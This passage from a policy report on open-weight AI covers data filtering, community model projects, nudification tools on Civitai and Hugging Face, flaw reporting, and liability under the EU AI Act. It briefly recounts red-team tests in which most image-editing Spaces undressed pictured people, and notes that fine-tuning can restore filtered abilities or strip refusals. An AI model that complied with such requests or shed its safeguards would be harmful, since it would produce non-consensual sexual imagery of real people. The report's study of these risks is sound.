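In some specialised models, fine-tuning can easily restore abilities weakened by filtering the training data. Maiwald and colleagues excluded viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties. This made the models worse at work on viral proteins without harming their other abilities. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which are available in public databases, restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

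O'Brien (2026), who led the original study, now worries that it was too optimistic. In 2025 he had played down the danger of supplying information in the prompt because he thought a person who could find the information would hardly need the model. He changed his mind after AI agents became capable enough to speed up the work of experts like himself. He fears that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and he wants them to invest in models that cannot learn dangerous material later or reason about it when someone supplies it.

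Filtering still protects against casual misuse and accidental damage, with few drawbacks, despite the criticism. The history also gives some support to the claim that open research corrects itself. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* describes a collection of 18 models that anyone can examine, with intermediate versions saved throughout training. Researchers at AISI, which had helped produce the study, were among those who exposed the weakness of filtering in protein models. Companies that filter their data often publish much less. Casper and colleagues note that model cards tend to leave out how much text a developer removed or how much computing it used for filtering, so outsiders can't tell why one filter succeeded and another failed.

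### Apertus and OLMo

Public institutions and non-profits with permanent staff avoid some of BigScience's problems. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus, the fully open Swiss model that Mozilla describes, and published it in September 2025. Public money paid for most of the work, and the institutions decided what to release.

Much of the documented safety work in community-run projects concerned training data. The projects masked personal details and excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies, even if the text was collected before the owners opted out. They also provided separate contact addresses for privacy and copyright complaints, so that people who find their personal details in a model's answers know whom to contact.

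The remedy is less certain. The developers planned a filter to remove people's personal details from the model's answers and advised users to check for an updated version every six months, but no filter was available at launch. Even a good filter would work only if users installed it and somebody in Switzerland kept it up to date for as long as people used the model.

OLMo is a series of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that led FlexOlmo. The institute publishes the models' weights, data, code and intermediate versions. Its staff make the decisions, and its money comes from its founder's philanthropy and from grants, including $152 million that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced in 2025 for open models. The institute filtered toxic text and personal data out of an early training dataset and published the tools. It has also trained chat versions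 to refuse harmful requests and reported how well they do so.

The institute has also tested a way to handle complaints. In August 2024, 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo at a conference in Las Vegas. A panel that included people from OLMo's safety programme judged their reports, paid for the useful ones, and decided whether to change the model's documentation. BigScience had nobody left to do this for BLOOM. OLMo's advantage comes more from having employees whose job includes safety than from its openness.

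### Work that lasts and work that needs staff

The projects differ most in what they could keep going:

| Project | Who did the work | Who paid | What continued after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Mostly unpaid volunteers, with help from Hugging Face | The French government, Hugging Face and contributors' employers | The charter and licence stayed online, but the model card went uncorrected |
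| BigCode | Company staff and volunteers | Mainly Hugging Face and ServiceNow | The organisers applied opt-outs to a later dataset |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Researchers at a non-profit, a government institute and a university | Their institutions, with donated computing | Others could reuse and test the code and models |
| Apertus | University and supercomputing staff | Mainly Swiss public funds | The institutions accepted complaints |
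| OLMo | Staff of a non-profit | Philanthropy, the US government and Nvidia | Staff released new versions and reviewed reported flaws |

All five groups could have held back their own releases, as a company could. The institutions behind Apertus and OLMo could have done so more easily, because they would still have had their staff and computers a few months later. BigScience had to fit its decisions around a supercomputer grant and its volunteers' free time. No outside body could have ordered any of the five to delay.

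Community projects do best at work that others can reuse without further help, such as a filter, a cleaned dataset, a set of test questions or a draft licence. O'Brien has moved to Geodesic Research, another safety organisation, but anyone can still run the filter he helped to build. Volunteers can finish this kind of work in a burst of enthusiasm, and a small non-profit can save dozens of later projects from repeating it. The work may still need attention when somebody discovers a mistake. The non-profit LAION, for example, had to withdraw a huge image dataset in 2023.

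Other safety work never ends. Somebody has to read complaints, test old models against new attacks, correct the documentation and warn users. Volunteers are badly suited to this work because it is dull, can become urgent at any moment, and brings little credit. The habits of the open-model community make it harder. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found developers on Hugging Face to be "nomadic", gathering around a new model and soon leaving for the next. Their contributions usually aim to improve performance, whereas much of the maintenance of ordinary open-source software involves fixing faults.

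One remedy is to pay for maintenance from the start. Funders usually give money or computing time to build a model, so the budget runs out at about the time the public starts using it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommends that funders tie renewals to regular reports on results. It also recommends requiring public-interest projects to set out who is responsible for what and to give people who are harmed a way to seek redress.

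A funder of a project like BigScience could reserve, say, a tenth of the grant for the three years after release. On a $5 million project, that would be $500,000, or about $167,000 a year. This would pay for one or two people to correct the documentation and answer reports. They could have fixed BLOOM's model card in their first week, but they could not recall the model or run an expensive worst-case study every few months.

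## What happens when harm is found after release

To limit the harm from a fault in a published model, someone has to report the fault to a person who can act. That person has to judge how serious it is, then repair the model or take copies out of circulation. Afterwards, someone should check that fewer people are exposed. OpenAI could do almost all of this itself when it reversed its GPT-4o update. With open models, several organisations have to cooperate, and some copies are on computers that none of them can reach.

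Hosting platforms have long had to respond to harm from image models. On the platform Civitai, users shared models that imitate real people, many of which were used to make sexual images without consent. When Civitai banned these models in 2025, users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. Researchers also discovered in 2023 that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators, contained links to images of child sexual abuse.

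### Discovery

The model-sharing site Civitai opened in November 2022. Most of its models are adapters, small files that change what a larger image model draws, such as by adding a new style or a particular person's face. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed about 221,000 adapters from the site's first two years and found that about 15 per cent, or roughly 33,000, imitated real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models that their makers had labelled "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total.

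Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96 per cent portrayed women. Some subjects were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. These counts do not measure how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Only 77 of the "Celebrity" models were labelled "nude", though almost 5,000 were labelled "sexy", and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some makers hid their models' purpose because the platforms' rules prohibited it.

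Civitai knew enough to ban models of real people long before it did so in May 2025, but it waited until its business was at risk. The first "Celebrity" model appeared in the month Civitai opened, and journalists were reporting on sexual misuse by 2023. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company attributed the ban to pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

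LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION published in 2022, was harder to examine. It lists nearly six billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. Earlier audits, which Wagner and Cetinic cite, had found other harmful content in LAION's datasets from 2021 onwards. The Stanford discovery came late, but outsiders could make it only because LAION had published its data.

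Hugging Face came under scrutiny again in July 2026. Besides storing models, it hosts Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model in the browser without downloading it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an artificial picture and plainly asked it to undress the person shown, and seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

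Bouchaud and Semenzin also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking the results, and none checked what users asked for.

To measure demand, the researchers put up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests for a week and returned only an error message. They received 1,081 different requests. About 790 were sexual, and about 655 of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a picture. Around 53 concerned a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved somebody recognisable, so most of the people pictured, if they were real, had no publicist or lawyer watching for misuse.

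Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73 per cent share of sexual requests as a minimum for tools of this type, because they had not advertised theirs for sexual use. The figure may be too high, since a user who got an error message could reword the request and try again, and each version would count separately. Nine models are too few to show how common the problem is across 1.5 million Spaces. But these were among the first image editors a visitor would find, and the test needed no special skill.

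### Reporting

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself usually does not know which model produced it, so she can report the picture but not the model. Platforms in the United States and Britain must now remove such pictures within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A complaint about the model has to reach whoever hosts it. When journalists asked Hugging Face in July 2025 about models that make these pictures, its head of communications advised people to report them on the site or by email, but did not answer when asked whether the company was also looking for them itself (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

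Reporting a flaw can be difficult even when researchers know exactly which model is at fault. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each accept reports only about their own systems, and the paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. Somebody who finds a weakness in five companies' models may therefore have to fill in five different forms.

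Reporting child abuse material carries extra risk, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime even for someone who means well. Few of the systems offered guidance on this.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and child-safety specialists. They then built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to many recipients:

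1. The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child abuse material. If it does, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and does not take the report.
2. The reporter answers at least six required questions. Others appear only when they are relevant, up to a total of 30.
3. The software turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' computers can read. The reporter can simply download this file, and by default the system keeps no copy.
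4. If the reporter wants to send it, the software uses the name of the affected model to suggest its developer and the relevant security teams and databases. The reporter chooses among them and sends the report to all of them at once.

FLARE-AI is available as a public demonstration. Security researchers have tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI, and one of the lead authors works there.

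#### When a flaw affects many derivatives

Longpre and colleagues' design does not yet track a flaw from one model into the models built from it, and they leave that for later work. Wagner and Cetinic show why this matters. They examined the ten most downloaded standalone models on Civitai, most of which descend from two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. When they asked only for a picture of a woman or a man, the models mostly drew women naked and men in professional clothes.

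A researcher who reported the harm only to Stable Diffusion's developer, Stability AI, would have missed most of the people involved. Each derivative of the model has its own maker, and other people may have copied it to several platforms or changed it again. Each maker would also have to test their own version.

To warn everyone affected, somebody would need a record of which models descend from the faulty one and a way to contact their makers. Hosting platforms are in the best position to do this because they already have a page for each model they host and could put the same warning on every affected page. That would help a business that had picked a faulty model by accident. But if the flaw is one that people can exploit, they could also use the warning to find models to download, so the platform might have to contact the makers privately first.

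A report can also reach its intended recipient without leading to action. The OECD's incident monitor, one of the 12 systems in the survey, has an entry on AI Forensics' findings, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*. Such entries help researchers count incidents, but they do not oblige a company to act.

### Triage

Whoever receives a report has to decide whether it is valid, how urgent it is and which remedy fits. LAION could decide easily because the material was illegal, but checking the links was hard because few organisations may lawfully look at what they lead to. LAION took the whole dataset offline and checked the links afterwards.

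Models of real people require more judgement. Civitai's earlier policy prohibited suggestive depictions of real people but did not ban models of them, so moderators looked mainly at the sample pictures rather than at what a model could produce. The ban in May 2025 gave moderators a much easier rule to apply, but it also removed some models with legitimate uses. The models that users saved from deletion included two of Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that people might want these for satire.

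Hugging Face's rules were less clear. Hawkins and colleagues read its policy as forbidding any content published without the consent of the people it represents. Some months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people, though it did ban sexual content made without consent. The policy may have changed in between, but a moderator could easily have been just as unsure what it banned. But uncertainty does not explain every delay. Transformer found a model that had been on the site for almost five months, even though its maker openly intended it for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance.

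A platform can save a lot of effort by investigating uploaders instead of judging each model separately. On Civitai, 2,804 people had posted "Celebrity" models, and 1,397 of them had posted only one. The other half were responsible for

34,439 − 1,397 = 33,042 models

or 96 per cent of the total. One person had posted 975. A moderator who reviewed that account could have dealt with as many models as 975 separate complaints would have covered. The same seems to have been true of the copies on Hugging Face, where Transformer found that a few users had uploaded much of the collection.

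For image-editing Spaces, adding a filter makes more sense than deleting them. More than a quarter of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded were for ordinary jobs, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture, and deleting a general-purpose editor would stop those too.

### Repair

Hugging Face can have such tools repaired because a Space runs through its platform. In this respect, a Space is more like a closed service than a downloaded model. A few authors had already added software that checks each picture before the user sees it.

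Hugging Face told the magazine WIRED that there was a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and that it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan cites this reply in a letter to the company published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

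A week after that reply, on 5 August, AI Forensics announced that it had built a prototype to test automatically whether a Space can produce such images. According to the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026), the prototype found Spaces that could. This is consistent with Hugging Face's reply, because testing a tool from outside is much easier than inspecting everything that passes through it. Hugging Face could run such a test on its most popular Spaces and suspend any that failed until the author added a filter. It would have to repeat the test, since authors can change their tools after passing, and the test would probably miss some private Spaces.

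LAION could repair its dataset but not the models developers had already trained on it. With the help of child-protection organisations, it compared the dataset with lists of known abuse material and removed 2,236 links. It published the cleaned version in August 2024, eight months after the discovery. Anyone who trained a model on that version would avoid the known material.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on part of LAION-5B. Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month about a year after the illegal images were discovered. The images may not have affected the model, since the links that LAION removed made up only about one in 2.6 million and the training used only part of the dataset. But retraining the model was the only sure way to remove any influence they had. Wagner and Cetinic add that cleaning the original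 data does little about adapters, which are trained on small collections of pictures that their makers seldom disclose.

#### The comparison with software

Defenders of open models often point out that open-source software has the same difficulty and copes with it. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the program's maintainers in private, and they write a fix and publish a new version. They include a reference number for the flaw so everyone can tell which versions it affects. Coordinating bodies such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University help when a flaw affects many products. The maintainers cannot make users install the new version, so old versions stay in use for years.

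The comparison works well for accidents. A hospital with a faulty transcription model has good reason to replace it once a better version appears. Better reporting would help such users a great deal. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting, and they designed their reports to work with the existing reference systems.

Releasing a fixed version works badly against misuse, because the person who decides whether to update is not the one who suffers. Someone who uses an image model to make fake nudes has no reason to install a version that refuses, and the old version will work just as well for them even if everyone else has replaced it. Browser updates work better because people with outdated browsers are the likely victims of the flaws, and an attacker can no longer exploit a flaw once everyone has installed the fix.

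A software fix may change only a few lines, which the makers of related programs can copy into their own code. But a model's behaviour depends on many weights at once, so its developer usually has to train a new version. The makers of derivatives then have to repeat their own training on that version, and an adapter made for the old model may not work with the new one.

Confirming that a repair has worked is also harder with a model than with ordinary software, where programmers can often reproduce a bug and check that it has gone. An image model may refuse a request many times and then comply. If it complies once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing, while a user who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting the image.

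### Removal

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, according to 404 Media, which relied on data from Wagner and Cetinic. The company had announced the change and given uploaders a short time before the deletions. Some users organised to save copies, and by July 2025 they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Deleting the models without notice would have given these users less time to copy them, but it would also have given people with harmless models less warning.

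At least a tenth of the deleted models were publicly available again within about two months. 404 Media did not find the rest on Hugging Face. If most of them were not on another public site either, the ban made tens of thousands of models much harder for newcomers to get.

Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. When Transformer's journalists sent the company links to the models they had found, it removed only some of them and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of those accounts still existed, although some or all of their content was gone. Many similar tools were still on the site. One user had more than a dozen aimed at prominent people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Hugging Face seems mainly to have removed what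 outsiders brought to its attention.

Regulators have had somewhat more influence. In late 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the site to create child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face changed its terms to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to prevent people from using it to make this material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The new duties do not cover fake nudes of adults, and enforcing them depends on somebody noticing a breach. More than six months later, AI Forensics found few safeguards in Spaces.

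AI Forensics' report led to further official action. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content. Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August how it reviews Spaces, how many it had removed and how a victim can complain.

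An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as covering both tools designed for nudification and tools without reasonable safeguards against it. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) asks who will enforce the ban and how likely it is to succeed. How far a host is liable for other people's models is a separate legal question.

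Each kind of removal affects different people:

| Action | Whom it affects | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a model's page | People looking for the model on that platform | Copies on other platforms and private computers |
| Suspending a Space | Everyone who used the tool in a browser | The same model in other tools or at home |
| Closing an uploader's account | People who relied on that person's collection | Copies that others have saved, and new accounts |
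| Removing search results | People who search for a victim's name | The page itself, for anyone who has the address |
| Withdrawing a dataset | Developers who have not yet downloaded it | Earlier copies and the models trained on them |

None of these amounts to a recall. LAION could ask people to replace their old copies of the dataset, but it could not make them do so or know who had. Civitai users had downloaded each "Celebrity" model about 430 times on average before the ban. Some of those downloads were repeats, and the most popular models raised the average, but deleting a typical model probably still left many private copies.

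Removal is still worthwhile because many people who misuse these tools depend on convenience. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that people usually generate such images on online services rather than on their own computers. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the first few websites refuse. Platforms can also keep material off their sites when they make it a priority. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for realistic pictures of minors.

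### Confirming that exposure fell

Platforms tend to report how much they have removed, but removals don't show how much harm was prevented. Civitai's 50,000 deletions would have prevented little harm if everyone who wanted those models got them from Hugging Face instead. Checking this would require measuring use on both platforms before and after the ban, and neither has published such figures.

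Research on politicians shows how difficult it is to undo harm after release. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz and colleagues (2026) searched websites linked to fake sexual images for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. They found 138 women and nine men who appeared in such images or in connection with them. More than a month after authorities seized one prolific site, Google still returned 47 records from it. Those pages may have been dead, in which case the number of search results would overstate how many images people could still see. But the results still associate politicians' names with the images, and Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove them as soon as authorities seize a site.

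Shultz also found that countries with specific laws against deepfakes did not have lower exposure, which he attributes to weak enforcement. But countries with a bigger problem may have been quicker to pass a law, and a national law has little effect on a foreign website. Shultz argues that removing images cannot stop people from making more with tools they have already downloaded.

Withdrawn services can also come back. In late 2025, after eSafety took action, a company withdrew three widely used "nudify" services from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. eSafety later reported that the services had been relaunched under a new owner. The regulator can pursue that owner, unlike a person with a private copy, but if it had stopped checking after the withdrawal, it would have wrongly counted the services as gone for good.

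Repeated tests would give a better picture of the tools that anyone can use. AI Forensics found that seven out of nine complied, but that sample is too small to measure progress. If seven-ninths of all such tools would comply, a second random sample of nine would contain five or fewer compliant tools about 12 per cent of the time. Hugging Face could test several hundred popular Spaces every month and publish the share that fail and how long it took to deal with each report. Private use would remain invisible, but outsiders could see whether the easiest ways of making these images were disappearing.

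## Who answers for harm

Deleting a model may prevent further harm, but it does not compensate people already harmed or penalise whoever was careless. When several people have shaped a model, victims and regulators may be unable to identify anyone who broke an enforceable duty.

### A model that rejects a job applicant

Suppose a company publishes a language model with 30 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A volunteer fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens of old hiring decisions and uploads the result to a hosting platform under a pseudonym. A business in the EU uses this version to rank job applicants. The old decisions were biased, so the model marks down women who have taken time off to have children, and one of them loses the chance of a job.

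Her strongest claim is against the business. She knows its name, and European equality law forbids an employer to discriminate against her, whatever software it uses. The EU AI Act will add duties, because it classes systems that select job applicants as high-risk. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a business that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its provider, the party that must answer for it. A provider has to manage the system's risks, check its data and document how it works. However, legislators have postponed these rules until late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank. The Commission is still drafting guidance on how the parties should divide responsibility.

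The other three parties owe her much less:

| Party | Can she identify it? | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that released the weights | Yes | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | The European Commission |
| Volunteer who modified them | Perhaps, with the platform's help | Probably none under the AI Act | A court, if she can prove negligence |
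| Platform that hosts the result | Yes | Deal with reports of illegal content | National regulators or the Commission |
| Business that uses it | Yes | Not discriminate, and later meet the high-risk rules | A court, and later national authorities |

The platform's duty comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, and a model that ranks applicants badly is not itself illegal content. The platform may be more useful to her for evidence of who opened the volunteer's account. The business would also have trouble recovering the cost from those who supplied the model, since the common open-source licences disclaim liability for faults.

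If someone were physically injured, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive would apply, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product. The injured person's best chance would again be a claim against the business nearest to them.

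Accountability is much weaker if there is no such business. Suppose the volunteer had instead removed the model's refusals, and a man at home had used it to write malicious software. The man would be responsible for the crime, but his victims might never find him, and the other parties would owe them no more than they owed the job applicant.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify how much a person can change a general-purpose model before becoming its provider. In guidelines on such models, the European Commission (2025) proposed that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As an indication, it set a limit of one third of the computation used to train the original. In the hiring example:

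- Original training: 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 30 billion × 20 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of the first figure is 9 × 10²³, or 250,000 times what the volunteer used. To reach that limit, the volunteer would have to fine-tune the model on 5 trillion tokens.

The Commission set the limit high so that most people who adapt models would escape these duties, according to its *General FAQ*. Even a modifier above the limit has to document only the changes and the new data. This protects hobbyists and small companies, but computation is a poor measure of danger, since a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can defeat a model's safeguards. The guidelines allow the Commission to argue that removing safeguards changes the systemic risk significantly, however little computation it takes. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

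According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act and the guidelines also leave unsettled who must ensure that a lightly modified model still complies. Perhaps nobody has to update its documentation, in which case the business in the example could be relying on the company's description of a model that the volunteer has since changed.

For the most capable models, the original developer may share responsibility for harm. The Commission justified its limit partly by reasoning that a developer cannot foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as removing refusals, and so supports the worst-case testing that OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

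### What model cards, policies and licences pass on

A careful business depends on documentation from people earlier in the chain. This can include the model card, the acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, and the licence, which grants legal rights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked for all three in the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026.

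| What they found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-related fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety probably overstates how well developers document it, because the researchers searched for safety-related keywords, which a card can contain without describing a single test. Chae and colleagues found that many cards only warn in general terms that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone tested it or when its safeguards failed. The most popular models were no better documented than the others, so user demand does not seem to improve documentation, which depended more on the developer's own habits.

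#### Why permissive licences conflict with use restrictions

Apache 2.0, the licence on 223 of the 500 models, gives everyone a broad right to use, change and redistribute the work. It sets out all the conditions for redistribution, and none of them concerns what people use the model for. A developer who adds a separate policy against, for example, covert surveillance is trying to take back a right the licence already granted. A licence that included the ban would not be open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids restrictions on fields of use.

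Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Most of them have an Apache licence, but Alibaba separately publishes a usage policy that the model cards do not mention. A user could reasonably follow the licence without knowing about the policy. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them.

Some developers avoid the conflict by writing restrictions into a custom licence, as Meta did for Llama and BigScience did for BLOOM. These licences have a better legal basis but may still be hard to enforce. They rely largely on copyright, which requires a human author, and no court has settled whether it protects model weights. The developer would also have to discover the breach, which may have happened on a private computer.

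EU law is more flexible than the open-source movement about restrictions on use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence with proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses can still count as free and open-source, although one that allows only non-commercial use does not. A developer could therefore ban dangerous uses and keep the legal benefits of openness, even if the Open Source Initiative rejected the licence.

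#### How restrictions disappear

Even a well-written restriction may not reach the person who uses the model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They could compare licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5 per cent of these links (128,568), the application's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Most of the conflicts involved licences written specially for AI models, and only 0.4 per cent of applications that used models under these licences kept a licence of that kind.

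The 35.5 per cent figure depends on how the researchers defined a conflict. When they applied a compatibility table used by an EU licensing tool, the share fell to 3.2 per cent. That table was designed for ordinary software and ignores restrictions on use, so it probably misses many real conflicts. But the higher figure may include some harmless cases, since programmers can release their own code under a permissive licence while the model inside keeps its original terms. Many conflicts also seem to result from carelessness, as a different licence would have resolved 86.4 per cent of them.

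Permissive licences normally require people to pass on the licence text and a notice naming the rights holder, but this information is often lost too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found that 95.8 per cent of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Among applications built on models that did have the proper documents, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice. An injured person who examined an application would therefore often find no record of whose model it used.

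### What developers of open models owe

The EU places fewer duties on developers of open models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models: keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a Linux Foundation guide, adds that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model.

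The reasoning is that an open release already makes a model transparent, but this is only partly true if the developer keeps the data private. In the hiring example, the company does not have to give the business the documentation that would have helped it most. The company must still respect copyright, but that does not help the job applicant.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced models. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider cannot avoid these duties by citing the model's safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

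A developer's duties under the Act last for as long as the model is in use, even if the developer has published the weights and can no longer fix or withdraw other people's copies.

#### Enforcement in the EU

These rules have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes this as the end of a cooperative period in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

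The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, businesses that build on models and complaints from the public, but it has few people to follow these up. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The job applicant's complaint would mostly concern the business, so national authorities would handle it. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for this work. For now, she would do better to rely on equality law.

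#### California, China and Washington

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU level. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law applies to both open and closed models, but it would not cover any of the four parties in the hiring example or any decentralised training run so far.

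China's main binding rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to those who offer a service to the Chinese public, so they can be applied more easily to a business that runs an open model than to somebody who only publishes weights. Tse and colleagues report that the national standards committee TC260 has recommended closer work between open-source developers and their communities, with clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties. Neither these recommendations nor the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote is binding, so a developer would not be fined for ignoring them.

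Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The ban would have been a much blunter rule. It would have given American companies a clear duty and the government an obvious party to punish, but done little about a volunteer who modified a Chinese model.

### Projects with no legal entity

A project cannot avoid the AI Act by not registering as a company. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, companies, public authorities and any "other body" that develops a model and places it on the market. When a consortium publishes a model, the Commission decides case by case who the provider is. It is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself.

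For Covenant-72B, the coordinator would presumably be Covenant AI. Training the model took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is above the 10²³ level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose, but well below the level for systemic risk. The coordinator would be harder to identify in a project like BigScience, whose members decided by consensus while Hugging Face did much of the management.

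Other limits in the Act may protect an informal project more than its lack of a legal entity does. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so a hobbyist's release may fall outside it. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but open-source providers are exempt unless their model has systemic risk. A pseudonymous group abroad could therefore have legal duties in the EU but no representative there for the Commission to contact.

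#### Suing the members

If there is no organisation to sue, a claimant can try to sue the people behind the project. American courts have begun to allow such suits against members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), who typically make decisions by voting with blockchain tokens.

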